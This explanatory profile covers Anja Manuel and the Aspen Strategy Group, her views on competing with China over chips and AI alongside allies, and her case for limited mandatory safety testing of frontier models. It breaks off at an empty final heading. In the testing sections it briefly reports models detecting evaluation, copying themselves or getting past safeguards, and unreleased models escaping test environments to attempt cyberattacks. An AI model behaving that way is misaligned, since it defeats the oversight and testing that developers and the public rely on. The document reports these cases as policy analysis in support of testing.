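# Anja Manuel and the Aspen Strategy Group on artificial intelligence and China

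## Who Anja Manuel is and what the Aspen Strategy Group does

Anja Manuel is an American lawyer, consultant and former diplomat who has run the Aspen Strategy Group since December 2021. The group is a bipartisan circle of current and former officials, scholars, executives and journalists within the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit based in Washington. In debates over artificial intelligence, she mainly argues that the United States must work with its allies to outcompete China in technology, and that the government should require a limited set of safety tests for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In her letter to guests in the Aspen Strategy Group's *2026 Aspen Security Forum* (2026), she described AI as "a powerful, helpful tool, and also a national-security threat".

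Export controls are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad. In this debate, they mostly concern advanced chips and the machines that make them. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and modify. Such models complicate both of Manuel's positions. A government cannot recall a model once people have copied it, so a safety test after release comes too late, and controls on future chip sales do not stop foreign users from running the copy on chips they already have.

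Manuel holds no public office and does not build AI. Her views matter mainly because she helps run meetings where people who have governed, and may govern again, hear arguments about what to do. The Aspen Strategy Group's members include Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser when the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China, and his colleague Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state. Two former CIA directors, Bill Burns and David Petraeus, are also members. Manuel has an advantage over a columnist with the same opinions, who would have to reach these people through print, but her access does not show that any of them took her advice.

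### The group and its activities

The Aspen Strategy Group grew out of an annual meeting on arms control that, by the group's own account, Paul Doty started at the Aspen Institute in 1971. The political scientist Joseph Nye recalls in *The Origins and Culture of the Aspen Strategy Group* that the meeting nearly ended in 1983, when the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations announced that they would stop financing the university consortium behind it. A Rockefeller officer suggested that his foundation might pay for something less academic, more bipartisan and closer to policy. Nye and his colleagues therefore looked for two co-chairs, each clearly identified with one party and respected by the other. They found Brent Scowcroft, who had been national security adviser to the Republican Gerald Ford, and William Perry, who had been a Pentagon under-secretary under the Democrat Jimmy Carter.

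The Aspen Strategy Group first met in August 1984 to discuss missile silos, the MX missile and Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. Condoleezza Rice, then a young Soviet specialist, took part. She later became secretary of state and now co-chairs the group with Nicholas Burns, who was President Biden's ambassador to China.

Discussion in the group's private meetings is off the record. Journalists who attend follow the Chatham House rule, under which they may use what they hear but may not name the speaker without permission. Nye thought that the reports and press briefings mattered less than getting "key policy people" to listen to one another away from Washington. He saw a changed mind as the mark of success, and recalled a high official who announced that he had changed his view on the missile shield. If Nye was right, outsiders can check very little of the group's most valuable work.

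The Aspen Strategy Group's central activity is a closed meeting each July. The group's *Summer Workshop* describes three days of roundtables among members, outside experts and administration officials, followed by a public collection of papers. More than fifty people attended in 2025, according to the group's *ASG Summer Workshop 2025* (2025). The theme changes every year: AI and national security in 2024, competition with China in 2025, and the Americas in 2026.

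The Aspen Security Forum is the public counterpart, a conference with officials, executives and journalists on stage. The Aspen Strategy Group's *Aspen Security Forum* dates the conference to 2010 and lists a shorter Washington edition for 9 December 2026. The summer 2027 Forum will take place in Napa, California. Regan Mertz (2026), in *Aspen Security Forum will not return to Aspen in 2027*, attributes the move to a six-month closure of Aspen's airport.

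The group calls itself "resolutely nonpartisan", but the Trump administration has not always agreed. In July 2025 the Pentagon barred several senior officers from attending that week's Forum. The Aspen Times' *‘Globalism’ prompts Pentagon to withdraw senior military officials from Aspen Security Forum* also quoted the chairman of the county's Republicans, who called the Aspen Institute "an extreme left leaning organization". But the administration's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, came to the 2026 Forum for a conversation with Manuel, and two Republican senators, John Cornyn and Bill Cassidy, spoke on a panel there about technology and American leadership.

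The third activity is Track II dialogue, in which former officials and experts from two countries talk when their governments find it hard to. The Aspen Strategy Group's *Track II Dialogues* lists earlier series with India and Brazil and a transatlantic one that began in 2018. The group launched its Chinese series in June 2013 with the Central Party School, where the Chinese Communist Party trains its officials, and with Xi Jinping's explicit endorsement. A second meeting followed in December 2014. The talks then lapsed for almost nine years before resuming in San Francisco in November 2023 and continuing in Beijing in April 2024, according to the Aspen Strategy Group's *The U.S.-China Track II Dialogue*. Their stated aim is to settle conflicts through diplomacy "rather than containment and confrontation". Manuel directs an organisation that talks to the party's school while she urges her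 country to outcompete China. The two are compatible, since rivals have reasons to talk, but the dialogue uses much softer language than she does when she calls for competition.

The group also runs a Rising Leaders Program for young professionals.

### Who pays for it

The Aspen Strategy Group publishes the names of its supporters but not how much each gives. The supporters include Bank of America, Chevron, the consultancy McKinsey, the Rockefeller Foundation, the Walton Family Foundation and wealthy individuals, some of whom are members of the group. An older list, the Aspen Institute's *Aspen Strategy Group Supporters*, also included Microsoft and the arms maker Lockheed Martin.

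The Forum has its own sponsors, which are more directly involved in the AI debate. The eight "Premier Partners" in 2026 were Amazon, Anduril (which makes autonomous weapons), Dow Jones, the Hewlett Foundation, Intel, Microsoft, the Rockefeller Foundation and the satellite company Vantor. Anthropic and Google were lower-tier sponsors. Several of these companies develop frontier models and would have to submit them to any mandatory tests. Intel, a chipmaker, is subject to export controls.

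Seven of the eight premier partners that sponsored the event, all but Rockefeller, had a speaker on the 2026 panels. Intel's head of government affairs and Hewlett's president both sat on the panel about AI and national security, and Anthropic's head of national security spoke on the one about China. The Aspen Institute's *Statement of Standards* (2015) bars funders from dictating or vetoing content or participants and gives the Institute the final say over topics and speakers. The overlap does not show that anyone broke that rule, since large technology companies are obvious guests for a discussion of AI, whoever pays. But the programme did give companies that helped pay for the event a hearing before an influential audience.

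### How she came to the post

Manuel studied law at Harvard and practised at WilmerHale before she joined the State Department. From 2005 to 2007 she was special assistant to Nicholas Burns, then under-secretary for political affairs, and was responsible for Asia policy, according to *Anja Manuel*, her official Aspen Strategy Group biography. Rice was secretary of state in those years, and she and Burns now co-chair the group.

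She taught courses on American policy in Asia and on technology policy at Stanford University from 2009 to 2019, and returned to the university in 2024, according to the Hoover Institution, a research centre there. In 2016 she published *This Brave New World: India, China, and the United States*. Her interest in China thus began well before the current wave of AI, and with diplomacy and trade more than with computing. None of her listed posts is technical.

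Manuel has been involved with Aspen since 2008. She became the group's director in 2019, working alongside Burns, who had led it for a decade. The Aspen Institute's *Nicholas Burns Stepping Down as Executive Director of the Aspen Strategy Group* (2021) announced on 22 December that he was leaving for the embassy in Beijing and that she would succeed him as executive director.

### The Defense Policy Board

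Manuel's most significant advisory post in government was on the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the Pentagon's leaders on strategy, the structure of the armed forces and regional policy. The Department of Defense's *Charter Defense Policy Board*, filed in September 2023, limits the board to 25 members, who are expected to meet three or four times a year. Members receive travel costs but no pay. They have access to senior officials but no power to make decisions. They may consider only questions that senior officials give them in writing, and the under-secretary for policy "may act upon" their advice but does not have to.

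An earlier version of the Aspen Strategy Group's *Anja Manuel* lists her as a member of the Defense Policy Board under Lloyd Austin, Biden's defense secretary. Her service very probably ended in the last week of April 2025. On 23 April, Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, signed the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a memorandum that dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees and gave officials two days to notify them. The Intercept's *Hegseth Purges Defense Advisory Board After MAGA Came For It* (2025) confirmed that the Defense Policy Board was one of those committees.

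The memorandum names no members, and it let the deputy secretary keep individual members where national security required it, so her departure that week is an inference, though a strong one. Her current official biography calls her a former member, as did Westmont College's *Anja Manuel* in November 2025. The Hoover Institution's page still lists her as a member but looks out of date. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026) reported on 29 June 2026 that the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, had appointed a new board of fifteen under Lighthizer, a former trade representative. She is not on the new board.

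Nothing suggests that her opinions on AI played a part in her removal. Hegseth removed all the members at once, and Austin had done something similar when he took office. The Pentagon cited a 45-day review. The Intercept noted that the announcement also followed an interview on Tucker Carlson's online show in which a dismissed Hegseth aide complained that the board was full of people hostile to Trump.

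Her other public appointment was to the California Export Council under Governor Jerry Brown. She also belongs to the International Leadership Council of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), which advises the think tank and has no official standing.

### Business interests

Manuel is also a principal of Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, a consultancy that helps American companies "navigate international markets". She founded it with Condoleezza Rice, the former national security adviser Stephen Hadley and the former defense secretary Robert Gates. Rice also co-chairs the Aspen Strategy Group, and Gates is a member. The official biography names the firm's partners but not its clients, so an outsider cannot tell whether those clients would gain or lose from the policies Manuel recommends. Companies that sell to China would want different policies from companies that compete with Chinese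 rivals.

She also sits on the boards of Ripple Labs, which builds payment services around digital currencies, and Hims & Hers Health, which sells medical treatment online. Neither company makes frontier models or advanced chips, so these roles seem to have little bearing on her AI positions.

Manuel serves on the Secure Innovation Advisory Board of Applied Materials, which is separate from its board of directors. The company makes machines that deposit, etch and treat the thin layers of material that form chips. China has been one of its largest markets, and since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell many of these machines to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. When the government refuses a licence, the company loses a sale. If the United States acts alone, the Chinese buyer may still get a machine from a foreign competitor such as Tokyo Electron of Japan.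 A company in this position would prefer loose controls, but if controls must be strict, it would prefer that Japan and the Netherlands impose them too.

That second preference matches Manuel's call for working with allies. The match shows little, because people with no stake in the industry also favor working with allies, since a control with a gap in it does not work. An interest does not prove influence on her views, but it is a reason to judge her arguments about chip equipment on their merits and to expect her to disclose the connection when she makes them.

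Manuel's official biography lists all three of her company roles. The 2026 Forum programme also listed her consulting job beside her Aspen title for her interview with Greer, whose trade decisions affect the kind of company her firm advises. The Aspen Strategy Group's *Conflict of Interest Policy* goes further for internal business, requiring staff to declare any actual, potential or apparent conflict and stay out of all conversations and decisions about the party concerned. Its first example, a staff member whose consulting client is also a possible sponsor, could easily apply to her. But staff make their declarations to a three-person management team of which she is the senior member, so her own go to herself and two colleagues who rank below her. The policy's examples also cover sponsors, speakers, members, applicants and the press, but not what staff publish under their own names.

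## Her case for competing with China alongside allies

Manuel set out her position on China most fully in *Compete, Contest, and Collaborate*, a chapter she wrote with Singh and Paine for an Aspen Strategy Group collection during the first Trump administration. They welcomed China's growth but accused it of systematically extracting advanced technology from the West. They thought that defensive measures such as investment screening and export controls were needed but would not be enough, and that Washington also had to strengthen American innovation and work more closely with allies. They used "contest" to mean blocking and punishing Chinese theft and coercion, "compete" to mean investing at home and organising allies, and "collaborate" to mean working with China where national security is not at stake.

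### What the paper asks of government

The authors distinguished China's aggressive methods from its legal ones. The aggressive methods included pressing some students to spy and sponsoring economic espionage, which by one commission's estimate cost American companies $180 billion to $540 billion a year. The legal ones included subsidies, buying stakes in American firms, hiring their staff, mining Western open-source databases, "especially in AI", and real innovation by companies such as Huawei and Tencent. The authors also classed China's practice of making Western companies hand over technology in return for access to its market as legal, although their conclusion treated it, like espionage, as a line China must not cross.

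The distinction matters for AI because much AI research and the weights of many models are public. Governments can punish theft, but none of the paper's proposals would stop a Chinese company from learning from what Americans publish.

To compete with China, the authors wanted a panel of scientists and business people to keep a current list of technologies worth protecting. They would punish particular firms through sanctions, trade cases and the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that companies may not supply without a licence. But they wanted officials to use the Entity List sparingly. When the government added Huawei in May 2019, the company lost access to Intel's chips, Google's Android system and the American 5G market. The authors thought that cutting off the chips and Android hurt American firms and arguably did nothing for security. They also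 recommended sanctions on the officials and companies behind the surveillance of Uyghurs.

Competing would cost far more. Federal research spending had fallen from almost 2% of GDP in 1964 to 0.7%, and the authors wanted at least 1%, or about $200 billion a year. They also wanted computer science as a core school subject, more technologists in government and more visas for skilled foreigners. They would still welcome Chinese students, with narrow limits on the research those students could join.

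The modest proposals for collaboration were that the United States accept private Chinese investment that passed security review, work with China on climate change and nuclear non-proliferation, and use its cheap solar panels.

The paper names three technologies that China must not dominate: AI, semiconductors and 5G. But few of its recommendations concern AI alone. It proposes joint research with allies, working groups to draft norms for the safe use of AI, and the surveillance sanctions. The rest is mostly general science and education policy, which would help AI along with other fields.

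### The Tech 10

The authors' main request was that allies join a group called the Tech 10. Its first members would be the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Australia, and others could apply if they accepted the same standards. Ministries of defence, intelligence and trade would meet regularly, with advice from universities and companies. They would share intelligence, coordinate narrow export controls and investment rules, and pool money and talent for research on AI, chips and quantum computing.

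The list left out the Netherlands and Taiwan, a serious gap because a group without either government could not control the supply of advanced chips. Alina Polyakova, writing in 2026 for CEPA, the think tank that Manuel advises, says that the Dutch company ASML has a virtual monopoly on the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC has 70% of the chip manufacturing market.

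Manuel had corrected this by 2021. In an interview that year with David Barboza of The Wire China, she described a structure whose membership would change with the subject. A working group on semiconductors might include the Netherlands and Taiwan, and one on AI standards might include Britain, Canada, Israel, India and the United States. Officials, technology leaders and academics would meet privately, much as they do at Aspen.

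She shared credit for the idea with Martijn Rasser and Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The version CNAS (2020) published also relied on an informal network rather than a treaty. It gave the European Union a seat without a vote and treated India as a candidate for later membership, whereas Manuel and her co-authors included India from the start.

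Part of the case for such a group was that China might otherwise set the world's technical standards. One reason to worry less, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), is that industry bodies write standards by consensus, no single faction can force its own through, and companies can ignore a bad one. But the fear has some basis, because a company gains power when its patented technology becomes the global standard. The fear is more justified for 5G, where equipment from different makers has to work together, than for AI models, which people can swap more easily.

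### What she kept and what she changed

In the 2021 interview Manuel called it "fanciful" to think that the United States could win the technology contest through export controls. During the Cold War, she said, some of the most advanced chips went only into missiles, and Washington could contain those chips. The best chips now run AI, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. She wanted America to "lift ourselves up rather than pushing the Chinese down".

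After the Biden administration imposed chip controls in October 2022, Bloomberg's *The ‘Tech War’ With China Is More of a Great Race* presented a conversation with Manuel as an explanation of why the United States must do better on AI, semiconductors and blockchain. She is a director of Ripple Labs, a blockchain company.

At a 2024 gathering, Manuel said there were two ways to win a race. One was to "hobble the other guy", which she said the Commerce Department was working on, and the other was to run faster. In a South China Morning Post column, *The failure of US industrial policy and 'China containment' looms*, Lo treated this as an admission that Washington was trying to cripple a rival. That fairly describes what she said the department was doing, but she was arguing for running faster.

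Her estimate of Chinese AI rose sharply in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that shook the stock market. She told The Washington Times (2025) that it was "virtually as good as our foundation models", and better in some areas. Her policy recommendations barely changed. She wanted Trump to restore the basic research money Congress had promised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and to work with allies on semiconductors without disrupting existing supply chains by moving production to the United States. She also hoped he would talk to Xi Jinping "early and often". Later that year, in U.S. News' *Former U.S. Diplomat*, she predicted that the United States and China would bargain hard over trade but that neither would want a complete break.

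By December 2025 she had taken a firmer line on chips. Just back from China, she joined a panel with Steve Biegun, a former deputy secretary of state, and Michael Pillsbury of the Heritage Foundation. She called it a mistake to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, according to the transcript, Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2025). When the moderator raised the argument that such sales keep China dependent on American technology, she answered that the Chinese would buy the chips while racing to replace them. She wanted the United States and its allies to deny China "choke point technologies", meaning the most advanced chips and the machines that make them.

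She still held her older preference, however. She thought the Biden administration "went a little far" with its controls, and that hobbling an opponent achieves "not very much" in the end. Her two views are compatible if controls are few and are used to gain time.

By then she put less emphasis on collaborating with China. Her earlier paper praised Chinese solar panels for making American electricity cheaper. In December 2025 she described whole mountains of them in rural southern China, powering data centres for Huawei and Tencent, as a sign that America was falling behind. She still supported Track II dialogue and thought Trump was right to keep talking to Xi, but as a way to avoid misunderstandings, and she no longer dwelt on joint projects.

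CISAC's *Entering Era with 'Extreme Cyberwarfare Enabled by AI'* reports her 2026 warning that the race was no longer just about chips and that open-source models like DeepSeek's were "nearly as good" as Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability.

No known hearing record lists her as a witness before Congress.

### The parity forecast

On 18 July 2025 Manuel told a Forum panel, "I think this is the year that the Chinese achieve parity with us" (Aspen Security Forum, *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era*, transcript, 2025). Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, agreed that the race was "neck and neck" and then put America months ahead. When the moderator asked what parity meant, Manuel named some leading developers and moved on to how each society uses AI, without giving a way to check the forecast.

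The closest available test of her forecast compares open-weight models with closed ones, since the strongest Chinese models have mostly been open and the strongest American ones closed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in October 2025 that the best open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months on an index of general capability. On that measure her forecast was wrong, though not by much. Epoch AI put the gap at four months for the first months of 2026, so it had not closed by then either.

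Other tests show a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train a model on public questions, even by accident.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag in hacking of four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity, published in October 2026, was six to seven months. By these figures, "nearly as good" as Mythos seems generous, at least for hacking, the ability that made Mythos alarming.

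China came closest to parity in October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that this model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of three other American flagships at 53. Yet *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the same model 93 days behind closed models on 3 December. The index compares models' scores on a given day, while Raschka measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. Amazon's open model Ergo was 177 days behind, so being open does not explain Kimi's strength.

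Open models may also become a less reliable measure of China's position. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. If he is right, the lag in open-weight models could grow even while China's best laboratories keep pace.

China is nowhere near parity in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. The shortage affects even Chinese companies with good models. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes how Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Releasing the model's weights let other organisations run it on their own computers.

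### Whether China is ahead in using AI

Manuel also claimed on that July panel that the Chinese were "eating our lunch" in putting AI to use. As evidence, she said that every Chinese pupil from kindergarten to the end of secondary school would have AI lessons from 1 September 2025, while the United States was taking "baby steps". The lessons show how seriously Beijing takes diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, but they don't measure how widely AI is used, and any effect on the workforce will take years to appear.

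Walker said that 200,000 Chinese companies were using AI and that about 600 million Chinese people reported using it. That is over two-fifths of the population, but he gave no American figure for comparison. He also cited the scholar Jeffrey Ding's argument that spreading a technology matters as much as inventing it. In 2023, analysts told American lawmakers that China's adoption of AI was weaker than Washington feared, according to SCMP, though that was before DeepSeek and the wave of cheap Chinese models.

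Better evidence for her claim comes from outside China. Polyakova reports that Chinese models account for 17.1% of the world's downloads of open-weight models, against 15.8% for American ones, which had more than 60% two years earlier. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since a company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while a hobbyist may download ten and use none. Most users of closed American models never download anything. China has therefore gained a lot of ground abroad in open models, but its lead in overall use is unproven.

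### The case for tighter chip controls first

Manuel's most serious hawkish critics agree with her about allies and research but would put chips first. In June, Feith (2026), a former senior director for technology on the National Security Council, told the Senate Banking Committee that computing power would probably decide the contest. His testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, cited estimates that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He thought controls had helped create this advantage and that Washington was letting it shrink.

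The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them in July, and approved the stronger H200 in December, although China had received no H200s as of April 2026. Chinese companies could also rent chips in foreign data centres. He cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power.

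Feith also answered the objection that controls push China to build its own industry. He pointed out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without facing comparable American controls, so selling it chips would not make it give up on self-reliance.

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee eight days before Manuel's December panel. Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and would gain from stricter controls. He called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor that Washington could control. He conceded that China was far ahead in electricity, having added more than ten times as much net generating capacity as the United States in 2024.

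China makes few good chips, yet its models are only three or four months behind American ones, which suggests that chips don't settle everything. But its laboratories also use smuggled and rented chips, and Feith and Chhabra both accuse them of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The small gap in models may therefore show that the controls leak and that following takes fewer resources than leading. Manuel's claim that hobbling a rival achieves little is hard to reconcile with the gap in computing power, but it looks sounder if the aim is to stop China from matching slightly older American models.

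### Whether allies will follow

Both approaches need allies. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China has a huge protected home market and vast production capacity, which only a coalition that pools its own demand and output can match. American companies designed more than 95% of the AI chips used in China, according to TIME, but the October 2022 export controls were still a gamble that depended on persuading allies to follow.

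Persuasion has worked best on a narrow target, ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which Washington and The Hague have coordinated since 2019 to keep out of China. Feith counts this as the clearest success of export controls, but he complains that Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sell China other tools, parts and servicing. He therefore backs the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to align their rules and, if they refused, apply American law to foreign products that rely on American technology. This is where he differs most from Manuel, who wants Washington to settle disagreements with allies in private and then present "a united front". Threats might close the gap in the controls faster, but they would lose some of the goodwill that the rest of her plan depends on.

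Another group of critics thinks Washington is already wasting that goodwill. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reported in June 2026 that the government had put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and that the European Union responded by stressing its digital sovereignty. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models as a result. Washington can cut off a foreign company's access to a closed American model, but not to open weights the company has already downloaded.

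Manuel largely agrees with this complaint. In December 2025 she described "raging inconsistencies" between America's treatment of its allies and its aims towards China. But the complaint also weakens her plan, which depends on the United States leading predictably.

The Trump administration has its own technology alliance, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. By June 2026, 35 countries had signed its declaration on AI. Six of the Tech 10 joined at the start: the United States, Britain, Australia, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Christopher Cytera, writing for CEPA, notes that Germany, France and Canada were missing, and that Taiwan and the Netherlands took part only as guests. The United Arab Emirates was a founding member, which suggests that alignment with Washington mattered more than the shared values Manuel and her co-authors required.

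Cytera found the members' duties vague. He also objected to the H200 decision, but for a different reason from Manuel's. His objection was that the United States was asking partners to coordinate their export controls while letting Nvidia sell to China for a 25% fee. He quoted Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, who called this "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington."

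## Her case for limited, mandatory testing of AI models

Under Manuel's plan for outcompeting China, the American government would mostly spend money and organise its allies, whereas her safety proposal would put a new duty on American companies. She made the case for it in a 2024 Financial Times op-ed, *It’s time for limited, mandatory testing for AI*. The op-ed had appeared by 16 October, when the Aspen Strategy Group released *Intelligent Defense* (2024), a collection that includes it. It probably appeared no earlier than January, because Manuel borrowed a phrase from the AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024), published that month.

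The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already urged the Senate in 2023 to adopt "preflight testing" for widely used models, perhaps similar to drug approval, as he recalls in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*.

### The comparison with drugs

Manuel writes that unsafe medicines killed many thousands of people in the nineteenth century, and that the United States and Europe gradually responded with safety laws and agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She says large language models such as GPT-4 help with science, education and film-making but can also create "severe national security risks". She argues that nobody would allow a new drug to be sold without testing its safety and efficacy, and that governments should likewise require safety tests for AI. She concedes that an "FDA for AI" may be a "blunt metaphor", a phrase she took from AI Now.

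Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts how American doctors in the 1930s unwittingly prescribed a toxic medicine that killed children. This episode supports Manuel's case better than the nineteenth-century charlatans do, because respectable people sold and prescribed the medicine, and basic testing would have exposed the poison. No law governed the safety of such drugs until Congress passed one the following year, after the deaths. Manuel wants governments to test AI "before we have a disaster", which is harder to get through a legislature.

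Manuel mentions both safety and efficacy when she discusses drugs, but she calls only for safety testing of AI. This is sensible, because AI Now found no consensus on what efficacy would mean for AI, and Congress did not require drug makers to prove efficacy until 1962.

### What "limited" leaves out

Manuel would require tests of only "the largest models", which would exempt most start-ups and the many companies that build products on other people's models. A law would need to set a numerical threshold for size. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory independent tests for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Size is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, since smaller models tend to reach the abilities of the previous year's largest ones.

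The dangers she has in mind are also few. At the Forum in July 2025 she listed cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and a model "jumping its own safeguards". Bias, copyright and lost jobs are not on the list. She praised Britain's testing institute as "completely not woke", which suggests that she leaves out bias deliberately, perhaps with Republican listeners in mind.

Her praise for that institute also suggests that she wants government bodies to do the testing, although a government can require tests that others run. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, supports a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have licensed private verifiers check the most powerful models against a government standard.

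The comparison with drugs implies that a model that fails should stay off the market, but Manuel did not say in her 2025 remarks who would decide or whether the developer could appeal. This matters a great deal to companies because a government veto could stop them from releasing a product, whereas having to take a test and report the result would be a small burden. Anthropic's proposal includes a veto. Under the Obernolte-Trahan bill, a state or federal attorney general would have to ask a court to block the release.

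### A "911" and a "Chernobyl"

On the panel where she forecast Chinese parity, Manuel described two ways that AI could cause a disaster, neither of which she thought was inevitable. In a "911 of AI", a person uses a model to do physical harm. Her example was someone outside any government trying to build a weapon of mass destruction with the equivalent of a PhD scientist "sitting on their shoulders". She said this had not happened yet. In a "Chernobyl of AI", the technology itself does the harm, for instance by copying itself or getting past its makers' safeguards.

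Others had already drawn the nuclear comparison. CNAS's *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) notes that the superpowers were absorbed in their arms race when a flawed reactor and a series of operators' mistakes caused the Chernobyl disaster, the worst nuclear accident of the Cold War. That precedent gives anyone who wants to win a technology race a good reason to want safety tests.

Misuse and runaway systems call for different tests. For misuse, testers measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task, and whether its refusals hold up against someone determined to get round them. For runaway systems, they give the model tools and a job in a sealed computer environment and watch what it does. The second kind of test is harder to trust, because the worrying behaviour may be rare. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that models can increasingly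 detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

Small versions of her "Chernobyl" have since occurred. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes several incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments inside leading companies, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. A check just before release would have come too late to prevent these incidents, so testing would have to start during development.

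### What the British institute shows

Manuel credited Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, with doing "something amazing" when he set up the UK institute. She said he did this three or four years earlier, but the institute grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It agreed with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to examine models before release, and it found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

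This is good evidence that government testers can find real faults, but weaker evidence for a mandate, because the companies take part voluntarily. CEPA attributes some of the companies' trust in the institute to its success in hiring from the leading laboratories. Mandatory testing might make them less forthcoming. The law firm TLT (2026) reported in August that the British government still relied on voluntary access and would consider regulation if that was not enough.

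The argument for making testing mandatory is that a company can stop cooperating with voluntary tests. A developer has the most reason to skip a test when its model is troubling and a rival is about to release a competing one.

### Whether a model can be tested like a drug

Unlike a pill, an AI model may change after approval. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* points out that current evaluations are based on the assumption that training ends before release. A system that keeps learning in use could change so much that the original results no longer apply. Even a fixed model can do more once someone connects it to new tools.

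The obvious remedy is to test models again after launch. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, calls for regular updates to both safety assessments and standards. Repeated testing would answer the objection, but regulators would then oversee companies permanently, which is much less limited than one check before launch.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes a different remedy, which is to regulate large developers instead of their individual models. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way because their risky products change quickly. Company-wide rules could cover the unreleased models that caused the 2026 incidents. Testing before release still helps against misuse by the public, because that misuse begins when the public gets access.

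The science of testing AI models is also immature. The Washington Examiner commentary acknowledges that "the tests don't exist yet" and that nobody can say when testers have done enough to call a system safe. Because the commentary supports mandatory testing, these points are hard to dismiss as an industry excuse.

The best reply comes from the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, whom the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites. She argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies had to produce evidence to get an agency's approval. The same could happen with AI, but in the meantime a regulator would have to approve models on little evidence or hold back useful ones. Manuel's short list of dangers makes this easier to manage, because testers can say much more about whether a model helps with a particular kind of cyberattack than about whether it is safe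 in general.

### Delay, incumbents and liability

Critics of the FDA think it is a poor model for AI regulation because it is slow. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that officials take the blame when an approved drug harms someone, but not when patients die waiting for a drug that works. The essay calls these uncounted deaths an "invisible graveyard". An AI regulator would face the same incentive, and its delays could hold back medical research or better defences against hackers.

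A deadline for testing would help. Under the 1938 US drug law, a company could generally start selling a new drug after 60 days if the FDA had not objected. A similar rule for AI would make the regulator justify a delay, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the testers were too short of staff to finish in time.

Testing could also protect the companies that are already large. They can afford compliance teams, while Manuel's size limit protects small companies only until they grow, so a newcomer would face the rule just as it became a serious competitor. Large developers have supported testing for some time. Anthropic argued for it in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* in March 2024, and Marcus reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed pre-release testing in 2026. Anthropic and Google both sponsor Manuel's Forum. Their support for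 testing suggests that they can bear the burden, but it is little evidence that a smaller rival could.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) modelled a market in which nobody knows how much harm a new algorithm will do to outsiders. They found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough to produce the best outcome for society. When tests were cheap, mandatory testing came close if developers were also liable for the harm their algorithms caused, even when they could not pay for all of it.

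Once a company has passed a test, it has little financial reason to prevent harms that the test did not cover and that fall on strangers. This result comes from a theoretical model and does not show how large the effect would be. But it is a reason to treat Manuel's mandate as one part of a policy, and her argument does not rule out liability as another.

### Testing at home while racing China

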